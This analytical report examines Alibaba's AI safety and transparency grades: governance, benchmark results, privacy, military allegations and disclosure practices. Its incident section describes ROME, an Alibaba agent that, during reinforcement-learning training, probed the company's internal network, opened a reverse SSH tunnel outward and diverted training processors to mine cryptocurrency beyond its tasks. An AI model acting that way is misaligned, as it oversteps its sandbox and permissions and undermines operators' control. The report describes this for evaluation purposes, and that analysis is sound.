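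Most of these zeros reflect missing information. Staff gave a zero wherever they had no evidence, so an unpublished policy with excellent protections would have scored the same as no policy. Alibaba's code mentions internal "rules and procedures", so the company probably has more detailed rules than the code itself. Employees can presumably read them, but the secrecy is still a problem because outside experts can't check whether the rules would protect someone who reports a dangerous model. According to the institute, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which makes the company's own rules more important.

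#### The retaliation case

The case that reviewers cited against Alibaba dates from August 2021, when a female employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Her account spread on Alibaba's internal network and Chinese social media, and Alibaba then fired the manager. Daniel Zhang, the chief executive at the time, called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment. Nothing in the institute's account connects the case to AI.

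In November 2021, Alibaba fired the woman as well, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten employees who had publicised the case inside the company. The following month, a vice-president who had resigned over the scandal sued her for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint. The institute, which relied on reports by the *Guardian* and Deutsche Welle, doesn't give the outcome of the lawsuit.

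One reviewer called this "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower". Alibaba gave a different reason for the dismissal, but the sequence of events looks bad. Alibaba had promised in its code not to retaliate, yet it fired a person who had made a serious complaint, along with colleagues who had drawn attention to it. Unlike the blank entries elsewhere, this is evidence of how Alibaba behaved.

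What happened to these 11 people is also relevant to AI, though only indirectly. The institute was assessing whether employees feel safe raising concerns, and a company's treatment of one kind of complaint can affect how employees feel about making another. An engineer who discovered that Alibaba was about to release a dangerous Qwen model might remember the 11 when deciding whether to speak up. The institute applied the same approach elsewhere, including in Google's entry, which describes a dispute over a sales manager's sexual misconduct. A tribunal later dismissed the employee's claims in that dispute.

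The case does not deserve too much weight. The dismissals were more than four and a half years old when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Under the institute's guidance, reviewers should give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases. The institute lists no newer case at Alibaba, but this is only mildly reassuring, because employees who saw what happened in 2021 might have decided to keep quiet.

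The case probably wasn't the main reason for the D-. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), already included it but gave Alibaba a D+ for governance. In July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F in this domain, although staff had found no reports of retaliation at any of them. Alibaba's thin Code of Ethics may have helped its grade, but Mistral had the same score for its whistleblower policy and still got an F. The published evidence doesn't explain why Alibaba's grade was higher than theirs.

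### What the institute recommends

The Future of Life Institute makes three recommendations to Alibaba:

- Publish a full safety framework and explain how the company governs safety.
- Do more safety research on its own initiative instead of deferring to regulators.
- Establish a whistleblower policy and publicise it.

All three recommendations address real gaps, but they aren't specific to Alibaba. Z.ai and DeepSeek received the same ones word for word, and some of the wording doesn't fit Alibaba. In the third, the institute says that a company needs a whistleblower policy "even absent reported incidents", although it describes the 2021 dismissals in the same report. It also says there is no clear whistleblowing channel, although the grading sheet mentions a compliance officer to whom Alibaba employees can report problems. The grading sheets are more informative about Alibaba's particular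 problems.

The institute also doesn't recommend the most obvious step for a company with an F in Risk Assessment, which is to run dangerous-capability evaluations and publish the results. A good safety framework would commit Alibaba to such tests, so the institute may have thought its first recommendation covered them. But it explicitly asks xAI for broader evaluations, even though xAI already publishes more of them than Alibaba does.

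Testing would probably raise Alibaba's score more than a weak framework would. xAI received a D for a published framework that doesn't say who makes the final decision about releasing a model. If Alibaba published something similar and moved from a D- to a D in that domain, its overall score would rise by only about 0.05, short of the 0.13 it needs for a D overall. If it matched Meta's D+ in Risk Assessment, its overall score would rise by at least 0.10 and perhaps by more than 0.20, which could be enough for a D.

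Meta got that D+ by testing its Muse Spark model for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, bringing in outside testers, and publishing the results. It concluded that the model could pose a high biological and chemical risk without safeguards. If Alibaba published a similar report on its next flagship, readers would also learn whether anyone at the company checks for these dangers before releasing a model, which is unclear from the blank entries.

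## Why Alibaba does better on model behaviour and incidents

Current Harms is Alibaba's best domain in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. It earned a C-, the same as Z.ai and well above Meta's D-. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better. Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help, so Alibaba could earn credit here without publishing anything.

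### Benchmark results

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and avoids social bias. One of the tests also checks that the model stays helpful, so a model that refuses everything doesn't get a top score. HELM AIR, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses when it should, using 5,694 prompts on 314 kinds of risk taken from government regulations and company policies.

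Forty-five research institutions developed TrustLLM, which uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The fourth set comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the set averages six tests of risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover hazardous virology questions, attacks on AI agents, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harmful acts in text-based games.

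The Future of Life Institute collected these results in May 2026:

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| HELM AIR (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | 56.3 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 |

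Qwen had the best HELM Safety score of the eight models with results. It tied with Anthropic's Claude on HELM AIR, where Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94. Qwen's second place on TrustLLM means less, because seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

Qwen does less well on the Center for AI Safety's tests, and its average makes its performance look better than it was. The average covers only five tests because Qwen has no result for the test of attacks on AI agents. The missing test is hard. Five of the seven models that took it scored 68 or worse, and the earlier Qwen3-Max scored 87.2. On the five tests that all eight models took, Gemini averages 55.6 and DeepSeek's V4 averages 54.1. Ranked on those five tests alone, Qwen would fall from fifth place to seventh, ahead of only Mistral's model.

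Qwen's worst result was 99.5 on the virology test, where lower is better. The test uses questions that experts think a model should refuse, and Qwen seems to have answered nearly all of them. Gemini also scored 99.5, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 and Claude 42.3. The same Qwen model scored 0.99 out of 1 on HarmBench, the jailbreak test in HELM Safety. A model can evidently refuse an obvious request for help with a crime but answer a technical question that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. The virology score seems to count only refusals, so it doesn't show whether Qwen's answers were any good. Still, the score is a reason to want the biological-risk tests that Alibaba hasn't published.

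Two of Gemini's numbers are unreliable. Its HELM Safety average leaves out a score of 0.00 on the test for social bias, and would be about 0.70 with it. The zero is probably a technical problem, because only exact answers count on the test and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96 on it. Gemini's average on HELM AIR is 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than all the scores it is based on. If the category scores are right, Gemini is still behind Qwen, but possibly by as little as 0.01.

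### The gap with Google DeepMind in December 2025

In the previous edition of the Index, Alibaba got a D+ in Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C, even though Qwen3 235B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on HELM AIR by 0.79 to 0.74. The Future of Life Institute used seven indicators in that edition, and Alibaba was clearly ahead on only one.

| Indicator | Alibaba (D+, 1.43) | Google DeepMind (C, 2.10) |
|---|---|---|
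| HELM Safety | Qwen3-Max not tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.91 |
| HELM AIR | Qwen3 235B: 0.79 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.74 |
| TrustLLM | Qwen3-Max: 0.62 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.63 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | Qwen3-Max: 71.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 67.8 |
| Safeguards against fine-tuning | Top model closed; other models open, with no protection against tampering | The same, plus a fine-tuning service with safety measures |
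| Watermarking | Labels that Chinese rules require | Its own watermark, SynthID, in text and images |
| User privacy | Trains on users' content, with no way to opt out | Trains on users' content, but not on data from Gemini for Google Cloud |

The missing HELM Safety result and the privacy policy are probably the most important differences. Qwen3-Max also had the worst average of the eight models on the Center for AI Safety's tests, though Gemini had the second worst. Qwen3-Max and Gemini were nearly equal overall on TrustLLM, but Qwen3-Max had the lowest truthfulness score of the eight, 0.47 against Gemini's 0.59.

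Other companies' grades suggest that HELM AIR had little effect on the domain scores. DeepSeek's R1 scored only 0.48 on it, yet DeepSeek's domain score of 1.67 was higher than Alibaba's. OpenAI's GPT-5 easily beat Gemini on three of the four benchmarks, but OpenAI's domain score was 1.77, well below Google DeepMind's. Watermarking may explain part of this gap. Reviewers praised Google's system, while OpenAI, according to the grading sheet, had no working watermark for text and only removable metadata for images.

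These differences explain why Google DeepMind scored higher than Alibaba, but they don't obviously justify a gap of 0.67. The gap may be this large partly because few reviewers graded this domain. All eight companies' scores in it are possible averages of three letter grades, which would be an unlikely coincidence if there had been many more reviewers. With three reviewers, the gap would disappear if two of them had each graded Alibaba one full letter higher, so it could arise without a large difference in evidence.

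In July 2026 Qwen was ahead of Gemini on all four published averages, but Google DeepMind still got the higher grade. If the institute rounds down, as its published scores suggest, the scores behind a C- and a C could be only 0.01 apart.

### Fine-tuning, watermarks and privacy

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It is a normal way to adapt a model to a task, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A company can check what customers do if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but if it releases them, it would need safeguards that survive further training.

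Alibaba keeps its most capable models, such as Qwen 3.5 Max, closed. It releases the weights of less capable models in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series, and institute staff found no tamper-resistant safeguards in them. This puts Alibaba between Anthropic, which releases no weights, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which release the weights of even their best models. Google also has an open-weight family, Gemma, so Alibaba's policy isn't unusual.

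The grading sheet gives Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai a shared "Yes" for watermarking because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. Staff don't report any checks of whether Qwen's products follow the standard, though they note that the government has acted against companies that don't comply.

The sheet is also more generous to the Chinese companies than to OpenAI. It classes OpenAI's image metadata as "No watermarking", but the hidden labels required by the Chinese standard are also metadata, and the standard makes marks within the content optional. The standard does go further by requiring visible labels on content that could mislead people. Whoever runs the service adds those labels, so someone running a downloaded Qwen model privately could leave them out.

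Of these three, Alibaba does worst on privacy. All nine companies train on users' content by default, but Anthropic lets consumers opt out, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral make exceptions for some business customers. Alibaba removes identifying details but offers no way to opt out. People worried about this can run an open-weight Qwen model on their own machines and send Alibaba nothing, though open weights also make Qwen's safeguards easy to remove.

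### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The only serious incident listed for Alibaba involved ROME, an AI agent with 30 billion parameters that an Alibaba team built from a Qwen3 model. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident. The researchers were training ROME with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. ROME's tasks involved running code and using software tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain mistakes.

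Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was running code, and that ROME had started the actions that caused it.

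In the most striking case, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This is a connection made from inside a network that can let outsiders in, even if a firewall blocks incoming connections. ROME also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks didn't include opening a tunnel or mining, and it didn't need to do either to complete them.

The researchers responded by sorting the problems in their logs into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built training tasks with hidden traps, such as a code-editing job in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut, and added examples of an agent completing such tasks safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that they also tightened the restrictions on the model.

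Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident, and the institute credits the company with being more open about such behaviour than its peers. That credit seems deserved, because the team published an embarrassing account when it could have blamed a configuration error and said nothing. It also wrote that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

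There is less evidence that the problem is solved. The team's account of the incident includes no test showing that the new training stopped the behaviour. The team also doesn't report how much computing power ROME diverted, what the tunnel connected to, or how the traffic got out when the team's sandbox system is supposed to limit network access. The firewall, rather than the researchers' own monitoring, detected the problem. Alibaba has since released ROME openly and used it in its own products.

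Reviewers may also have given Alibaba credit that belonged to Z.ai. Alibaba's entry on incidents lists five emergency measures, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and an incident team on call around the clock. The entry attributes them to the company survey, which Alibaba never returned. The text is almost word for word what Z.ai answered, so staff probably pasted it into the wrong entry. The published comments don't show whether this affected Alibaba's grade. At least some reviewers must have seen the answers in the right place, because the institute praises Z.ai for its incident response.

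Alibaba also benefits from comparison with its competitors on this indicator. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety on its platforms. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. ROME caused no known harm outside Alibaba. However, much of the evidence against the American companies comes from US courts and English-language journalism, where harm to Qwen's users in China is less likely to appear.

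### Allegations of military ties

Current Harms also covers military use of AI. Staff recorded two past projects between Alibaba and Norinco, a state-owned Chinese defence company. The two companies co-founded a business called Qianxun SI in 2015 and worked together in 2019 on uses of BeiDou, China's satellite-navigation system.

The more serious claims come from the US government, and Alibaba disputes them. In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba should go on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military, according to Bloomberg. In November, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States, but said it could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them "completely false" and described the leak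 as a "malicious PR operation" meant to damage a US-China trade deal.

None of this is direct evidence about Qwen. The projects with Norinco date from before the first Qwen model, and the institute doesn't mention AI in its summary of the memo. The US government had also taken stronger action against Z.ai, which it put on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. As of June 2026, the institute listed only a Pentagon recommendation against Alibaba.

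The allegations probably had little effect on Alibaba's grade. Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, whose model reportedly had a role in a strike on an Iranian school. Military use is better documented at Western companies. Several announce their defence contracts openly, and Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence. On the Chinese military specifically, there is an unproven allegation and a denial, and the grading sheet lists no Alibaba policy on military use that might help settle the matter.

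### Why one result doesn't cover every copy of Qwen

The benchmark results in the July 2026 edition are for a preview of a closed model that Alibaba runs on its own servers. The Qwen models that people can download are less capable, and the Index has no scores for them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's results for TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's tests were for the closed Qwen3-Max, but its HELM AIR table lists an open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, compressed to use less memory. The 0.79 in that table is therefore weak evidence about Qwen3-Max.

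Results can also change a lot from one release to the next. On the five Center for AI Safety tests run on both models, Qwen3-Max averaged 68.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max averaged 56.3. Even the same model can behave differently in two products, because the companies that run it choose its instructions, content filters and tools.

Modified copies are harder still to judge. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight Qwen model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the original's HELM score would then be meaningless for the new version. Well-intentioned changes can also cause problems. Alibaba's own engineers made ROME by training an ordinary Qwen3 model on hundreds of billions of additional words and word fragments and more than a million records of agents at work. They wanted a better programming assistant, but for a time the model also mined cryptocurrency.

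HELM Safety and HELM AIR would probably not have predicted this, since they mostly test how a model answers prompts, not what it does with access to a server. The test of attacks on AI agents comes closer, but it is the one test with no result for Qwen 3.6 Max. Concordia AI and CAICT have tested other Qwen models, but they can't test every modified copy. A company that builds a product on Qwen would have to test its own version of the model, with the tools and permissions the model will have in that product.

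## What Alibaba discloses, by two measures

A company that builds a product on Qwen could plan its own tests better if it knew which dangers Alibaba had tested for, what safeguards it had added and how well they worked. Alibaba does poorly on two ratings of this kind of openness. It received a D for Information Sharing in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and 26 points out of 100 in the latest edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025. Alibaba explains how its models work and where to get them, but publishes very little about their risks.

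### The D for Information Sharing

This domain has ten indicators. The table shows what staff at the Future of Life Institute recorded for Alibaba on eight of them.

| Indicator | Alibaba | Companies that did more |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Not public | Anthropic, xAI |
| Behaviour specification | No detailed specification | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | No submission; not based in a G7 country | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
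| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No public stance | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI signed one chapter |
| Seoul safety commitments | Not signed | Every company except Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| The institute's survey | No response | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |
| October 2025 statement on superintelligence | No signatures | Z.ai's chief executive; a few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
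| Reporting of serious incidents | Duties under Chinese law | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its model before a user types anything. If Alibaba published Qwen's system prompt, customers could see which safeguards depend on it and which come from training. This matters for open-weight models because people who download one can write their own system prompt and may lose any protection Alibaba's provided.

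A behaviour specification is a detailed public account of how a company wants its model to behave. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long and ranks the sources of instructions the model should follow when they conflict. Without such a document, a customer who gets a strange answer from Qwen can't tell whether it is an error or what Alibaba intended.

But both gaps are common among the nine companies. Only two publish system prompts, and only two publish a detailed specification. Google DeepMind publishes neither and still received a B-.

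Alibaba also stayed out of three international schemes. In the G7's scheme, developers answer questions on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers online. Such schemes may not be a fair test of a Chinese company, but some Western companies stay out too. Meta, for example, submitted no answers to the G7 and declined to sign the EU code.

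The entry on incidents describes Chinese law, not anything Alibaba has done. AI service providers in China must remove unlawful content, correct their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Staff put the same text in the entries for DeepSeek and Z.ai. The rules mainly concern illegal content, so they wouldn't necessarily cover a model that tried to get around its developer's controls.

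The same entry leaves out the best evidence in Alibaba's favour, its published account of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency. The institute wants companies to disclose warning signs they find during development, and Alibaba did so in that account. The institute praises this disclosure elsewhere, so reviewers may have considered it anyway.

The remaining two indicators cover public talk of extreme risks and efforts to influence AI safety laws. For the first, the institute considers how often, prominently and specifically a company and its leaders discuss catastrophes that AI could cause. For the second, it considers public statements, testimony, consultation responses and coalition membership.

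Companies' statements about safety are weak evidence of safe practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, yet the company has weakened its commitment to pause development. The institute similarly complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI send reassuring messages that don't match their commercial conduct.

Still, these two indicators may have helped Alibaba. It got a D and DeepSeek a D-, although their entries match on all eight indicators in the table. The difference probably comes from the other two indicators or from what reviewers had read about ROME. It may be tiny, given how the institute seems to round its scores.

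Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI all got a D in this domain, but their records are very different, so the shared grade doesn't mean they are equally open. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence. xAI publishes system prompts and signed both the Seoul commitments and part of the EU code. Alibaba could therefore sign several documents without improving its grade.

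### The unanswered survey

Alibaba did not return the institute's survey for either of the two editions that have graded it, December 2025 and July 2026.

Other companies used the survey to disclose new facts, some of them unflattering. Anthropic said it had put most of its safety framework into practice. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

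The questions about outside testing would have been the most useful ones for Alibaba to answer. It could have named any outside testers or said it had none. The 2026 survey also asks whether testers have financial or governance ties to the company, or depend on it for business. Those answers would let outsiders judge how independent the tests were.

Alibaba could also have described its current rules for whistleblowers, its safety teams and how it monitors its own use of its models.

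Alibaba's silence could mean that it does little safety work, that nobody had time to fill in the form, or that it didn't want the institute to publish its answers.

### How Stanford counts disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Stanford researchers (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses a checklist of 100 questions, each worth one point, instead of expert grades. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use.

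Each question has a written rule for what earns the point and an example of a good answer. This makes the scores easier to check than the letter grades in the AI Safety Index, where each reviewer decides how much a piece of evidence counts. But there is no partial credit, and every question has the same weight, so a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used to train its model as for publishing tests of the model's risks.

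The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on their own disclosures, and seven did. They used public documents to score six companies that did not, including Alibaba, because of those companies' importance. For Alibaba, they scored Qwen 3, its flagship model in May 2025.

To avoid missing Chinese sources, Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker on the team do an extra round of searching, and they ran a separate search with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found more than the researchers on 16 of the questions about Alibaba and less on another 16. The team combined the results, but since each search missed information the other had found, both could have missed some of the same documents.

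Two researchers then scored every answer independently. Across all 13 companies, they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage. Anthropic and DeepSeek responded even though they hadn't written reports, but Wan and colleagues don't mention a response from Alibaba.

Not taking part probably lowered Alibaba's score. The seven reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that the researchers wrote. On 59% of the questions about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. Much of this information isn't public until a company shares it.

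Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive. To check this, the researchers looked at six questions that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its training code or a list of changes to its model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. Alibaba scored 4. It looks fairly ordinary in this small sample, and some of its low total is probably because it didn't take part.

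### How Alibaba won and lost points

Stanford CRFM's report on Alibaba gives a reason for every score, and a few examples show how strict the scoring could be.

Alibaba earned the point for the size of its training data because its technical report gives the total, 36 trillion tokens. It earned no point for the languages in that data, even though it lists all 119. The rule requires the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the text, and Alibaba doesn't give any shares.

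Alibaba also earned no point for disclosing train-test overlap, which is how much of a benchmark appears in a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Alibaba disclosed the overlap for its earlier Qwen 2 model but not for Qwen 3. None of the other 12 companies earned the point either.

The researchers found no information about outside testing before release, so they gave Alibaba a 0. Alibaba could have earned the point by naming the testers and the terms of their work, or by disclosing that there were no outside testers.

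Other decisions were generous. On the question of how a company enforces its acceptable use rules, Alibaba earned the point for a sentence in its Qwen chatbot's terms of service, which says it "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms" to find violations. The sentence doesn't explain who reviews a suspected violation or what happens to the user. Alibaba also earned a point for describing how it wants its model to respond, based on a line in the technical report about helpfulness, engagement and style. The AI Safety Index has a much higher standard for a behaviour specification, so Alibaba's entry there is empty.

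The two ratings differ even more on promises to government bodies. Stanford gave Alibaba a full point for joining the Chinese AI safety commitments published by CAICT, but one reviewer for the AI Safety Index dismissed the same kind of commitments as generic. Both judgements are reasonable, because Stanford's researchers checked only whether Alibaba had disclosed a promise, while the Index's reviewers assessed its quality.

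Stanford's researchers found no information on Alibaba's whistleblower protections, but they may have missed a code of ethics that staff at the Future of Life Institute found, which includes a promise not to retaliate. The code probably wouldn't have earned the point, since the company must also disclose how it investigates reports and whether anyone outside the company oversees the process. A company can therefore score 0 even if it has disclosed some of the required information.

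### What the 26 points cover

Stanford CRFM lists Alibaba's total as 26, which matches the sum of the individual scores in its report on the company. The table groups all 100 questions by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Alibaba's points |
|---|---|---|
| Risks, safeguards built into the model, and protection against theft | 10 | 0 |
| Monitoring and reporting of problems after release | 7 | 0 |
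| Rules for the model's behaviour and use, safeguards for customers, and accountability | 17 | 8 |
| Training data | 20 | 3 |
| Computing power, training methods, cost and staff | 14 | 3 |
| The model's design, access and abilities | 12 | 7 |
| Release and distribution | 8 | 5 |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 12 | 0 |

The first two rows come closest to what the AI Safety Index measures, and Alibaba has no points in either. It published no list of the risks it considered for Qwen 3, no results from risk tests and no account of the safeguards it added in training. The researchers also found no bug bounty covering the model, no process for reporting its flaws and no promise not to penalize people who test it in good faith. Alibaba also scored 0 on risk thresholds, which Stanford counts under release.

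Only Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which makes image models, scored 0 on all of these first 17 questions. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards.

The eight points in the third row are relevant to safety, but they mostly concern the terms on which people use Qwen. For example, Alibaba says who may use its chatbot and for what, and offers business customers a service that filters harmful content. It also lets users see the model's written reasoning. Some of this would be useful to a customer, but none of it shows whether Alibaba tested Qwen 3 for dangerous abilities.

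Alibaba is much more open about the model's design and release. It publishes the architecture in enough detail for others to build the same kind of model, lists the abilities it tried to improve, and gives customers notice before it withdraws an old version. Software developers need this information to choose Qwen and keep a product running on it, so Alibaba has a commercial reason to publish it. The company has much less reason to publish a test that makes its model look dangerous.

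Alibaba's disclosure about data and computing power is poor, but this is weaker evidence about safety. The company doesn't disclose how much computing power, energy or money it used to train Qwen 3. It also doesn't name its sources of licensed text, although Stanford's researchers found a Chinese news report of what appears to be a licensing deal with the state broadcaster China Media Group. People who care about copyright or the environment have good reason to want these facts, but someone worried about cyberattacks would learn little from them.

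### How Alibaba compares with other developers

Alibaba came tenth of 13 in Stanford's index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places with 95, 72 and 66 points. All three mainly sell AI to businesses, and none is in the AI Safety Index. The table covers the eight companies in both indexes.

| Company | Stanford, December 2025 | Information Sharing, July 2026 | AI Safety Index overall, July 2026 |
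|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+, 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in Stanford's index) | 41 | B- | C, 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- | C, 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D- | F, 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+, 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D-, 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | D- | F, 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | D | F, 0.65 |

Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average.

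The two ratings rank most of these companies in a similar order, partly because they cover many of the same topics, including system prompts, outside testing, bug bounties, whistleblowing and incident reports.

DeepSeek is the main exception. It beat Alibaba by six points in Stanford's index but scored well below it in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The two companies got the same score on 88 of Stanford's 100 questions. Of the other 12, DeepSeek earned the point on nine and Alibaba on three.

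Three of DeepSeek's nine extra points are for computing power. It disclosed how long it took to train its R1 model, what hardware it used and how it divided computing power between teams. Only two of the nine are for risks and the safeguards built into the model. Alibaba's three extra points are for its policy on withdrawing old versions and for the protections it offers developers and business customers. DeepSeek's lead therefore shows that it is more open, but is little evidence of which company is more careful.

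Z.ai isn't in Stanford's index. It didn't respond when the researchers contacted it under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but it later answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic also answered that survey but left Stanford's researchers to write its report. Refusing one request is therefore weak evidence that a company is secretive, but Alibaba did not help with either rating.

### Why open weights earn few points

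Qwen 3 is an open-weight model, but only one of the 100 questions behind its transparency score of 26 is about open weights. Most of the information covered by the other questions isn't in a downloaded model. Someone with the weights can run and test Qwen 3, but can't learn from them which texts Alibaba trained it on, what tests Alibaba ran before release or who else is using it.

Releasing the weights did help Alibaba with a few other questions. The configuration file that comes with Qwen 3 describes the model's architecture. The licence helped with questions about who may use the model and for what, because it sets no restrictions and the rules give a point for that.

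Open-weight developers average 50 points in Stanford's index, compared with 35 for closed developers, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average 30.

Open release also makes some questions harder to answer, since a developer can't easily see what people do with a model on their own machines. Stanford allows for this in some cases. For example, a developer gets the point for the question about the biggest business users if it says it doesn't have the data, but Alibaba hasn't said this.

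In material that Stanford's researchers collected, Alibaba reports more than 300 million downloads of Qwen models, 100,000 models that other developers have built from them and 90,000 business deployments. It also says that its Quark app, which runs on Qwen 3, has more than 200 million users in China. These figures show that Qwen is popular but don't show what people use it for. None of them earned a point, because the questions require details such as monthly queries or the split between consumers and businesses.

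The score could fall if Stanford rated Alibaba's current flagship. Alibaba now keeps its most capable models closed, so it would lose the point for open weights and perhaps some points for the model's design. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 after its flagship went from open to closed, and it lost all 15 of its points for data, computing power and other inputs. Stanford had also made its questions stricter, so the change to a closed model explains only part of that drop.

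### Why disclosure is not the same as safety

Stanford gives a point for admitting to a gap on each of 18 questions where Alibaba scored 0, including those on outside testing, risk thresholds, protection against theft, bug bounties and whistleblowing. A company with Alibaba's 26 points could raise its score to 44, ahead of Google and OpenAI, by announcing that it did none of these 18 things.

Rewarding such admissions makes sense because they help customers. If Alibaba said that nobody outside the company had tested a model, a hospital or bank would know that it had to arrange its own tests. But the admission would raise Alibaba's score without making the company any safer, so readers could easily mistake the higher score for better safety.

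A model can behave well even if its developer publishes little about it. Alibaba earned no points for risk tests of Qwen 3, yet the later Qwen 3.6 Max did very well on HELM Safety. Stanford's researchers couldn't have credited such a result even if it had existed at the time, because they count only what the developer itself discloses about its risk tests.

Openness doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. xAI publishes the instructions it gives Grok, which Alibaba doesn't do for Qwen, but xAI got an F in Current Harms and Alibaba got a C-.

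## Reading Alibaba's grade over time and against other companies

Alibaba has appeared in only two editions of the AI Safety Index, too few to show a trend. Its overall score fell from 0.98 in December 2025 to 0.87 in July 2026, though its letter grade stayed at D-. Its rank rose from last of eight companies to sixth of nine.

The July score is still current. The Future of Life Institute's homepage still listed the summer edition on December 2, 2026. The institute released its last winter edition in early December 2025, so a new one may appear soon.

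### Why Alibaba rose in the ranking

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not in the Index | 0.33 | |

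Alibaba moved up two places because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a grade point and fell below it. Mistral entered at the bottom, so Alibaba ranked sixth of nine rather than sixth of eight. If Alibaba had kept its score of 0.98, it would have come fifth.

xAI and DeepSeek fell for reasons unrelated to Alibaba. Each company got a lower grade in four of the six domains. In December 2025, xAI had used the institute's survey to describe its whistleblower protections. It then left the survey unanswered for the first time, and its governance grade fell from a D to an F.

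### How each domain changed

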